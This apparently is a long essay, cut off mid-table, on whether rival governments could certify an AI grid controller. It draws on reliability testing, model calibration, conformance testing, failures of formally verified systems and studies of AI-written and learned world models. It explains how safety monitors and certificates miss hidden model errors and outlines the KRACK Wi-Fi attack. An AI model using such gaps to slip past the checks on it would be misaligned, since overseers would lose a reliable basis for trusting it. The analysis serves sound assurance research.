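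To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, a figure often used in aviation, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. The grid's limit is much looser, but supporting it would still take 3,000 years without a large blackout. Observing 300 grids for ten years would be equivalent only if they all resembled the shared grid in every way that matters.

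Two papers from 1993 explored ways around this limit for safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

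They also examined whether testers could extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves. In one experiment, a program's failure rate dropped to about 8 in 10,000 inputs after the testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the failure rate would reach the target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take around 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. To believe after such a test that the system will typically run for a million hours before failing, the observer must have more or less believed it beforehand. If feasible testing hardly changes anyone's opinion,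 a state that suspects the model at the start will still suspect it at the end, which is a problem when the states involved are rivals.

Rare faults can also be numerous. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a world model has a hundred omissions this rare, one of them will cause an error every 50 years on average, and ten years of logs may well contain none of these errors.

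Computers have since become fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this, but pointed out that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method for checking whether an answer is correct. They also corrected readers who thought their earlier paper had set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can establish. That limit depends on the system and on the evidence they can feasibly collect.

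Simulation helps much less when the model itself is in question. The governments could run their controller for three billion simulated hours in an afternoon, but this would only test the controller against the grid model. Testing the model requires evidence from the real grid, which accumulates only in real time.

### Checking a model part by part

To establish such limits, engineers usually test a system's parts rather than the whole system, then calculate how often the whole would fail. Suppose a large blackout requires three safeguards to fail on the same occasion, and each passes 300 tests without a failure. Each then fails at most about once in 100 occasions, and multiplying the three rates gives a limit of about one in a million for the blackout. This takes 900 tests, whereas testing the three safeguards together would take three million.

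The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If an ice storm disables all three once in 10,000 occasions, the true risk is at least 100 times the calculated one. The 900 tests would probably not reveal this, because one failure in 10,000 occasions is far below the allowed rate of one in 100.

Butler and Finelli show exactly where the difficulty lies. For two parts A and B, the probability that both fail is

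P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)]

Testing the parts separately determines the first term. The bracket measures how much the two parts tend to fail together, and it must be tiny for the whole system to be very reliable. Without some further argument, we can only show that it is tiny by watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

Engineers can often argue that physical breakdowns will be independent, since they can put components in separate housings with separate power supplies. The argument is much weaker for design mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program. When run on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers have nothing in common,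 because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Two governments' grid models would therefore probably both do worst on the same unusual winter night, even if their engineers had read different textbooks.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions among components that are all working correctly. For example, when a blackout spreads from line to line, every relay along the way may be working correctly.

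Sound overapproximations avoid part of this problem. If engineers have a guaranteed range for each part's behaviour, they can combine the worst cases without assuming independence. But they still need a complete list of the ways the parts affect one another. That list seems manageable for two power stations joined by a single line, though it would have to include the gas pipeline that supplies both. It is much harder to complete when the parts include traders, operators and software that all react to one another.

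### A wrong number or a missing mechanism

When a model and the data disagree, engineers usually adjust the model's parameters until they match. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a more honest procedure, which treats the model as imperfect even with its best parameters. In O'Hagan's later notation, an observation is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here η is the model's output under conditions x with parameters θ, and e is measurement error. The term δ is the model discrepancy, the difference between the model and reality that remains when every parameter has its true value.

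*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) shows how leaving out δ misleads an analyst. In its example, a machine yields 0.65 units of work per unit of effort at low effort, but friction reduces the yield as effort rises. The analyst fits a straight line, which ignores friction. With unlimited data, the estimated yield converges to 0.605 if effort ranges from 0.1 to 2, 0.565 if it ranges from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 if it ranges from 2 to 6. The statistical uncertainty shrinks to zero in each case, so the analyst becomes certain of a wrong value that depends on the range of effort observed.

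Including δ brings the uncertainty back and allows good predictions within the range of the data. But for any value of θ, some δ makes the total match reality perfectly, so even unlimited data within that range cannot separate θ from δ. Outside that range, the data do not determine δ.

On the grid this could be dangerous. Suppose that after the loss of 500 megawatts the frequency falls at 0.10 hertz per second, when the model predicted 0.08. The grid's inertia may be 20% lower than the engineers thought, or their inertia estimate may be right and 125 megawatts of rooftop solar panels may have switched off in response to the disturbance. Both explanations fit the measurement equally well. Now suppose the grid loses 1,500 megawatts. Under the first explanation, the frequency falls at 0.30 hertz per second. Under the second, if the larger shock disconnects 3,000 megawatts of solar panels, it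 falls at 0.72 hertz per second, and the controller has less than half as much time to respond as it would under the first.

Engineers could learn more by measuring the inertia directly, or by testing how the panels' electronics respond to a sudden change in frequency, but not by collecting more logs of small disturbances. O'Hagan likewise finds that the machine's yield becomes easier to estimate once the analyst adds outside knowledge about friction, such as that it is zero at zero effort and increases with effort. He warns that predicting beyond the data requires even better knowledge of this kind.

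### Conformance testing

Conformance testing looks for evidence that a model is sound by comparing observed behaviour with the behaviours the model allows. A single observation the model does not allow shows that it is unsound. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) therefore treats the test as a search for starting conditions and inputs that make the built system behave differently from the model.

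How much a pass is worth depends partly on what the engineers compare. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes three versions:

- Reachset conformance compares the possible outputs at each moment. If the model never allows a frequency below 49 hertz, the real frequency never falls below it either.
- Trace conformance compares whole sequences of outputs, so it also covers properties that depend on order and timing.
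- Simulation conformance also covers properties of the system's internal state.

The weakest version, the reachset test, can miss serious errors. Suppose the real frequency over two steps is either normal both times or low both times, while the model allows only one normal step and one low step, in either order. At each step, both the model and the real grid can be normal or low, so the model passes the test. Yet "the frequency is never low twice in a row" is true in the model and false on the grid. A relay that trips after two low readings could therefore trip on the grid but never in the model.

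*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the real system. The definition covers all possible test cases, but engineers have only a finite set of measurements from a real system, so they can check only whether those measurements stay inside the model's reachable set.

By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 independent disturbances all stay within the set, the chance that the next one leaves it is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided that it comes from the same mix of conditions. Even if all 30 of the cases that Ajeyemi and colleagues simulated on their 39-bus grid had stayed inside the tube, the upper limit would have been about 1 in 10. The engineers must also test the set on fresh data, because if they widened it until it contained all 3,000 disturbances, those same disturbances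 were bound to pass.

A pass of this kind is still useful to rivals because each side can choose its own test cases, keep them secret until the model is final, and publish any that the model fails. The side that trusts the model least has the strongest reason to search thoroughly for failures.

### Can physics replace observation?

Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark, who advocate provably safe AI, appeal to the fundamental laws of physics. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter extremely well, so the credibility of a model built on them would not depend on a few years of logs.

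Dickson and other critics object that nobody has anything like a complete set of rules for the systems that matter most, such as human bodies and societies. Working models of higher-level behaviour rely on local approximations. For instance, quantum mechanics governs the insulation in a transformer, but engineers predict its ageing from curves fitted to laboratory tests. Even with perfect laws, predictions would require measurements of the starting state, which are far out of reach for a human brain. Groundwater models have a milder version of both problems. Oreskes and colleagues explain that the equations in these models average over the pores in the rock and lose whatever happens at a smaller scale.

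Defenders answer that the critics attack an extreme version of the idea. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make any pathogen on a fixed list requires a model of the machine, not a simulation of the human body. This reply is fair for narrow properties but weaker for "no large blackout", which depends on nearly everything connected to the grid.

Physics seems most useful as a source of bounds. Energy conservation limits how fast the frequency can fall for a given loss of power and a given inertia. This limit holds even on nights unlike any in the logs, when a fitted curve may be wrong. O'Hagan's analyst lacked this outside knowledge. But the engineers still have to find out how much power could be lost at once, which may depend on a factory setting that switches off a million solar inverters at the same frequency.

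### When the AI system changes the conditions

All of this evidence comes from the grid before the new controller took over. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability estimate holds only for the environment in which testers obtained it, and that nobody knew how to convert it into an estimate for another environment. An AI system that runs a grid alters its own environment. Traders learn which requests it grants, attackers study its behavior, and operators who no longer handle routine faults get out of practice.

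Zou draws on research into causation to distinguish predicting what will happen from predicting what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. The grid's logs may show few overloaded lines on icy nights because the operators reduced the flow whenever ice was forecast. A model that learns from these logs can correctly predict few overloads on icy nights as long as the operators stay in charge. But a controller that relies on the model may treat ice as harmless and stop reducing the flow.

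The two governments could introduce the controller gradually, starting with one region and a narrow range of loads, and compare the model with new observations at each stage. This would produce evidence about the grid as the controller runs it. But each extension, and each update to the controller's software, changes the conditions and makes the earlier years without a blackout weaker evidence. If the system changed once a year, no version would have more than a year of operating record, and both governments would expect a year without a large blackout even from a controller ten times as dangerous as their limit allows.

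## Failures of systems that had been proved or certified safe

The two governments would learn little from the new controller's record for years, but they could study other systems that engineers had proved correct or regulators had certified. Some of these systems later failed, and investigators could usually identify which assumption was wrong. The errors included wrong parameters, wrong model structure and unmodeled effects.

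### Bugs around the proof

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when some servers crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are hard to get right, so researchers have built versions with machine-checked proofs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three of them, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and deliberately disrupting the network and the disks. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

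| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: ordinary code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program was true whatever happened |

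The components with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Verdi's server treated the result of one network read as a client's whole request, and it crashed when half a request arrived. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over one that can lose or repeat messages. A grid controller would also need a shim layer, to turn meter readings into the model's variables and its decisions into switch movements.

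In one case, the verified code itself failed. When a recovering Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the lead server crashed because a verified function ran out of memory. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The tool bugs matter for any treaty in which each side checks proofs at home. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that AI systems can safely write proofs even if they hallucinate, because a small, verified checker will reject anything invalid. In IronFleet, the core of the verifier was sound, but the surrounding build tool read the first line of the verifier's report and stopped before the line about the crash, so any program could pass, even one that asserted a falsehood. The developers fixed this by changing the order in which the tool looked for the two lines. A simple precaution is to submit a false statement now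 and then and confirm that the checker rejects it.

The other specification bug, which led to a disagreement, was that IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The servers did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had set out to prove "linearizability", which, as they understood the term, did not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code. Rival governments would have much more reason to exploit an ambiguous term than these two research groups, which were on good terms.

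Verified software still fails in similar places. A cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which advertised formal verification, gave wrong outputs because of a bug in its intrinsics layer, the functions that stand for individual processor instructions. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticised Cryspen for making no announcement, which left an advisory most developers would never see as the only notice. A week later, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) said the company had started revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more clearly. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core chips of the SP1 Hypercube virtual machine. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, credits the project with strong security properties for certain parts, but also describes gaps that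 were found only later.

### The Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

WPA2 is the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks adopted in the 2000s. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and the encryption that follows it had a proof of its own. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without contradicting either proof. Their attack, called KRACK, works like this:

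1. After the third message, the device installs the key and starts numbering its encrypted packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker blocks the device's fourth message. The access point concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.
4. New packets now go out with the same key and the same numbers as old ones.

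The last step breaks the encryption because the key and the packet number determine a string of bits k, which the device combines with the text p to get the encrypted packet c = p ⊕ k. If two packets share the same k, then c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂, and anyone who knows or guesses one text can work out the other.

*Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) explains how the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi got past a formal proof. The handshake proof showed that both sides end up with a secret key, but it did not model installing the key. The encryption proof assumed that no packet number repeats under the same key. Vanhoef (2017) pointed out that nobody had proved the combination secure. An auditor who checked either proof line by line would have found nothing wrong. Vanhoef got the idea for the attack while rereading open-source Wi-Fi code, when he wondered what would happen if the function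 that installs the key were called twice.

Manufacturers changed their devices to stop them reinstalling a key already in use. A year later, The Register (2018) reported that Vanhoef and Piessens had found the updated standard still vulnerable to a version of the attack on the key that all devices in a network share, and that several manufacturers' patches had flaws of their own. Other researchers later built a formal model in which the attacker can exploit repeated packet numbers. The model reproduces the attack when the countermeasures are absent, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures are enough to keep the keys secret. Formal methods could therefore represent the flaw, but only after someone had thought of it.

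### Proofs that held

The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs on the same computer separate. The proof covers 8,700 lines of code and took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. At the start, professional attackers were able to take over an ordinary quadcopter. Later they attacked an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, whose computer ran seL4. The organisers gave them full control of the camera software. They could crash it, but could not break out of it or disturb the flight controls.

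The engineers had verified only some of the helicopter's software. The proof showed that an attacker in one compartment could not reach the others, so the camera software did not need to be secure. This is encouraging for the shared grid, because it may be feasible to prove a narrow property such as "nothing outside this program can send a switching command".

The seL4 proof relies on a model in which the processor works as its manual describes. The proof did not cover leaks like those used by Meltdown, an attack published in January 2018 that reads protected memory through side effects of speculative execution in certain processors. The seL4 developers added a workaround for the affected chips.

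AI has since greatly reduced the labour. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem described proofs that the AI model Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes but can only sample the possible inputs. It turned them into proofs that no input of the permitted size causes a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The work took a few weeks and exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

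The guarantee has clear limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists:

- It covers 239 specified entry points, and says nothing about other ways into the libraries.
- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program must run as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory.
- The proofs refer to a model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system.

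Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, so a library with one of these proofs usually runs outside the proof's domain of validity. It may well be just as safe there, but the proof does not show it. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two firms believe is the first published proof covering a complete program of a common type on x86. Both projects verify the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

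Even a very large proof rests on assumptions that people have to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program can check without human help. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the program does not verify. These are about 1/250 the length of the proof, short enough that a team from each of two states could plausibly read them.

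### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Japanese government licensed the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1966 on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed about 3.1 metres, the height measured at a nearby harbour in 1960 after an earthquake in Chile. The operator, TEPCO, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. On 11 March 2011 the water reached about 14 to 15 metres around the main reactor buildings, which stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and three reactors melted down.

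The assumed tsunami height was a wrong parameter, and the evidence for it had always been thin. Good tsunami records on that coast go back about 400 years. By the 3/n rule, if no wave of a given size occurred in 400 years, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 0.75%, which is far too high for a nuclear plant.

The plant also depended on backups that could fail together. It had 13 emergency diesel generators, enough to cover many separate breakdowns, but most of them, or the switchboards they relied on, were in basements near the sea. After the flood, only one generator could still supply power.

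Better estimates existed before the accident. In 2002 a government earthquake committee concluded that a large tsunami could originate anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this conclusion to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The company treated the figure as a trial calculation, asked a civil engineering society to study the matter, and kept the plant running. It gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The existing science was enough to show that the licence rested on a doubtful estimate, but TEPCO decided when to report the new figure and would have had to pay for a higher wall. A state that wants its controller to keep its certificate would be in much the same position.

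The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had put it on ground 14.8 metres high, far above the tsunami height assumed in its design at the time, and its reactors shut down safely. In 2013 Japan's new regulator introduced stricter rules on tsunamis and backup power and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones.

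### The Boeing 737 MAX and its pilots

The 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upward. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing accepted this in its safety assessment partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017.

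In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew tried to counter it for several minutes before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. In flight, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and several warnings at once, and the pilots had to work out the cause while dealing with them. A US congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

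After the crash, the FAA repeated the mistake of relying on pilots to respond quickly and correctly. It told airlines to remind them of the existing procedure. Its analysts estimated that, without a software change, the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft stayed in service while Boeing worked on the change. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

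Almost every country had accepted the aircraft on the strength of the FAA's certificate. They withdrew their acceptance in this order:

- 11 March: China, followed by Indonesia. The FAA issued a notice that the aircraft was still airworthy.
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and then the European Union, among others.
- 13 March: Canada, and a few hours later the United States.

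The FAA knew the Boeing 737 MAX better than any other regulator but was among the last to ground it. It said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes, which satellite tracking supplied on 13 March 2019. China had no better data, but grounded the aircraft because two new ones had crashed soon after take-off within five months. China and the United States were in a trade dispute at the time, so an observer could have read China's order as caution or as politics, but the decision was right in either case.

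Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and push less hard, and regulators required simulator training for pilots. Regulators took much longer to accept the aircraft again than they had taken to ground it. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, and Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021 with some additional conditions. China approved it in December 2021, but Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. For more than two years, the same repaired aircraft was acceptable in the United States but out of passenger service in China. A shared grid cannot operate this way, because a controller that one state has stopped accepting cannot keep running the other state's half.

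### Assumptions that new mathematics removes

The safety assessments for Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX relied from the start on bad estimates of how large a tsunami could be and how pilots would respond. A certificate can also depend on a premise that every expert has good reason to accept, until someone shows that it is false.

Theoretical computer scientists had long relied on two unproven assumptions. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis was that no method could find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points with an exponent below 3. Researchers had used these hypotheses to derive limits on how fast many other problems can be solved. In October 2026 Alman and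 Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which gives methods with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

In practice the change is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting any overhead. But a proof that assumes the hypothesis no longer proves anything. Engineers could often repair such a certificate by substituting a weaker premise, such as "no method takes fewer than n to the power 1.9 steps", but they could then only hope that nobody improves the method further.

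Such a loss would be harmful in cryptography. The grid model would probably assume that no attacker can forge a signed command, which is true only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

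The companies informed the US government first. A state that was not told would know that some assumption in its certificates might be false, but not which one, and its proof checker would still accept every proof. A runtime monitor would not detect the problem either, because the grid behaves exactly as the model predicts until somebody sends the forged command. Secrecy may well be right here, since publishing the methods would help attackers, but it means that one party to a treaty could know that a shared model is unsound and have a good reason not to tell the other.

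Designers can prepare for this by building a system that stays safe if either of two assumptions holds. Signal's handshake, for example, combines an older key exchange with a post-quantum one, so recorded messages should stay secret if either remains unbroken. Designers can also give certificates an expiry date. The sensible lifetime of a certificate that depends on an unproved conjecture is probably getting shorter as AI systems solve more open problems.

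### How often certified systems fail

These cases do not give a failure rate, because they leave out certified systems that worked as planned and flawed ones that have not yet met the conditions that would expose their flaws. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys verified software in real use, which is a start on counting the systems a rate would have to include. Calculating a rate would also require hours of operation and an equally thorough search for faults in every system.

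Verified systems have compared well with unverified ones. Fonseca and colleagues searched a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. But they also searched the three verified systems specifically for protocol bugs and found none.

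Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, can be compared more fairly because researchers can give them all the same input. Fonseca and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yang and others found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in parts of the CompCert compiler that its machine-checked proof did not cover at the time.

A handwritten proof is weaker protection. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) notes that EPaxos, a protocol published with a formal specification and a handwritten safety proof, had a safety bug that went undiscovered for several years.

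Bugs are easy to find in systems that haven't been proved correct. The AI-based tool in *Specula* (2026) found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new, although developers had confirmed only 68 of the 89 that the researchers reported. Verified code can also help find bugs in other code. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) describes how researchers compared a verified implementation of the protocol behind secure websites with other implementations and exposed FREAK, a vulnerability in roughly a third of the servers that used the protocol.

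Regulators do not let uncertified commercial reactors or airliners operate, so certified ones can only be compared with each other. The same regulator certified the 737 MAX and the previous generation of 737. The MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly 650,000 flights before March 2019, or about 3 per million, while the previous generation had well under 0.2 per million. With only two crashes, the 95% range for the MAX is wide, from about 0.4 to 11 per million, but even the low end is at least twice the older aircraft's rate.

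## Experiments on world models written or learned by AI

Two governments that share a grid would have to model every line, relay, generator and control room on it. Suppose there are 50,000 components and an engineer needs half a day to describe each one properly. The first version would take 100 engineers a year, and crews would keep changing relay settings and taking lines out for repair during that time. A model that also covered markets or diseases would be larger still. AI systems, which already write millions of lines of proof, would probably have to write most of any large world model.

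They could do this in two ways. A language model can read a description of the grid and write a formal model as code or equations, or a neural network can learn from the grid's logs how its state changes after each action. People can run the network but cannot read what it has learned. In Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, the network is at Level 1, while the written model could reach Level 3 if experts audited all of it.

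### Well-formed and faithful models

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models write world models that are both well formed (they run and are consistent) and faithful (they describe the situation that people had in mind). They gave five language models short descriptions and asked for formal games, which list the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probabilities of what happens next and what each player observes. The 410 world models covered nine games with known rules, nine open-ended situations (such as decisions about scarce resources) and 14 situations that depend on local customs.

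The researchers used three kinds of check:

- The mechanical check asks whether the model runs, whether its probabilities add up to one and whether its states and endings fit together.
- The structural check compares the model with a reference. For the games, the researchers had written a complete reference model themselves.
- The semantic check goes through a list of things the model should include and things it should not invent.

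The structural check ignores names and, for the games, follows both models for up to three moves. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. The F1 score is 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision). A model that contains the whole reference but is four times as large has a coverage of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

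Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The mean F1 was 0.366 and the median 0.178. The game models mostly had too much structure. For a bidding game with two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 wrote four, which expanded its game model to 101 states, although the description ruled out invented bids. A planner using it would consider strategies that do not exist in the real game. All 27 of Claude's game models were well formed, but their mean F1 of 0.171 was the lowest of the five AI models. Llama 3.3, an older AI model, had the most exact matches (nine).

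The F1 score penalises a model for describing the same events in finer detail, so a score of 0.366 doesn't mean that almost two-thirds of a typical model is wrong. One hand-written test model that missed almost nothing scored only 0.68. The researchers switched off the language models' extended reasoning for the games, so the results may understate what those language models can do. Even so, a certificate would depend on which version of the game the AI happened to write.

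The open-ended situations were harder, and 104 of 135 world models passed the mechanical audit. Four of the five language models mostly left things out, with precision between 0.77 and 0.86 but coverage between 0.21 and 0.38. GPT-5.6 Sol's world models all ran but had the lowest coverage. These scores came from a rougher check against a list of expected features, so they are not comparable with the game scores. For a safety proof, omissions are worse than additions. But additions can also do harm, because in a model with probabilities an invented outcome takes probability away from the real ones.

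The world models also differed in whether they included chance. Ten of the 11 open-ended models by Claude that the researchers compared contained random events, but only one of the 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a model without chance, the probability of a blackout is either 0 or 1 once everyone's actions are fixed, so limiting it to 1 in 1,000 has little meaning.

The semantic check missed most of these errors. All 135 game models passed it, including the one with invented bids. Repeating the request did not reliably expose errors either. Each language model attempted each game three times, giving 45 sets of three game models. The three game models were equivalent in 15 sets, but they matched the reference in only four of those. In the other 11, an engineer who took agreement as a sign of correctness would have been misled.

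### The effect of a country's name

Djaffal and colleagues also changed only the country in a description. In one case, a robot handles an anonymous complaint against a manager, with no evidence attached. When the setting was India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model with eight states, in which the robot could get from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the setting was Native American, in the United States, the complaint had to pass through a chain of 16 states.

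In another case, a robot arranges seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member says privately that the venue prefers to separate them. Llama's model of this dinner allowed a complaint to end in dismissal only when the description named no country. Across the two cases, the set of possible endings changed in 15 combinations of language model and location. No model used a stereotyped word, and across all the cultural cases, naming the country changed each language model's average semantic score by at most 0.019. The structural score fell much more for some language models. For example, Qwen 3.8's fell from 0.686 to 0.543.

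The evidence that the name itself has an effect is still weak. The researchers took one sample per condition, at a setting that allows random variation, and in the games even identical requests produced different models. One researcher judged how serious the changes were, and nobody has yet established whether any of them are unjustified.

For rival states, even a suspicion of this kind would be a serious problem. Suppose an AI system drafts the override procedures for two control rooms. In its model, operators in one country can open a cross-border line after a single alarm, while those in the other need three confirmations. The certified blackout risk would then depend partly on what the language model associates with each country. The governments could test for this by swapping the two countries' names in the description and generating the model many times. The swap should change only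 the names in the model.

### Learned models that are wrong without showing it

Networks that learn from data have a similar problem, because they can be wrong without triggering the usual warning signs. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied robots whose neural network turns camera images into a compact state and predicts how that state changes after each action. A second network estimates how safe each state is, and a safe backup policy takes over when the estimate for the next state falls too low. Errors in the first network can make the safety estimate wrong too.

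Their correction compares each predicted state with the state the network infers from the next image. It uses the recent errors to draw a region around the new prediction, then takes the lowest safety estimate in that region. Poor recent predictions enlarge the region, up to a fixed limit, which makes the robot more cautious.

In one test, a simulated car learned from 1,500 drives on a normal surface and then entered a slippery area that made it 1.5 times as fast. One existing method looks for disagreement among several networks, but they agreed and were all wrong. Another checks whether the safety estimate is consistent with its later values, but its error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the area. The car crashed with both methods, while the new correction steered it away from the obstacle.

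In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The new method had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers distorted the timing or delayed the images, the new method had the highest success rate, but the method based on disagreement had fewer failures, partly because it often made the arm stall.

They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, some of which would have missed the bin. Under normal conditions, all the methods prevented many of the misses. When the images were ten steps old, the best of the older methods prevented only half as many misses as the new one.

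The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than these results might suggest. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error leaves the region in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks in longer runs. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble those used for calibration, an assumption that may fail once the safe policy starts to intervene. It limits prediction errors rather than accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

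### When the true possibility is missing

A certificate can instead cover a list of possible worlds, as a proof over a credal set does. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured what happens when the true world is not on the list. In its example, an AI agent plans to delete a folder that it remembers as holding temporary files, but someone may have since started using the folder for shared results. The agent may delete the folder only if doing so is safe in every world still on the list. If no action passes this test, the agent makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or leaves the decision to someone else.

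The probability of an unsafe action is at most α + β. Here α is the chance that the method wrongly discards the true world from the list, and β is the chance that the true world was never on it. The researchers set α at 5% and tested the method in a simulator, with 4,000 cases in each of ten repetitions. An agent that simply acted on the most plausible world was unsafe in 41.2% of cases. With a complete list, the certificate reduced this to 2.6%. They then removed the true world from some of the lists:

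| Cases with the true world missing | Unsafe actions | Upper limit (α + β) |
|---|---|---|
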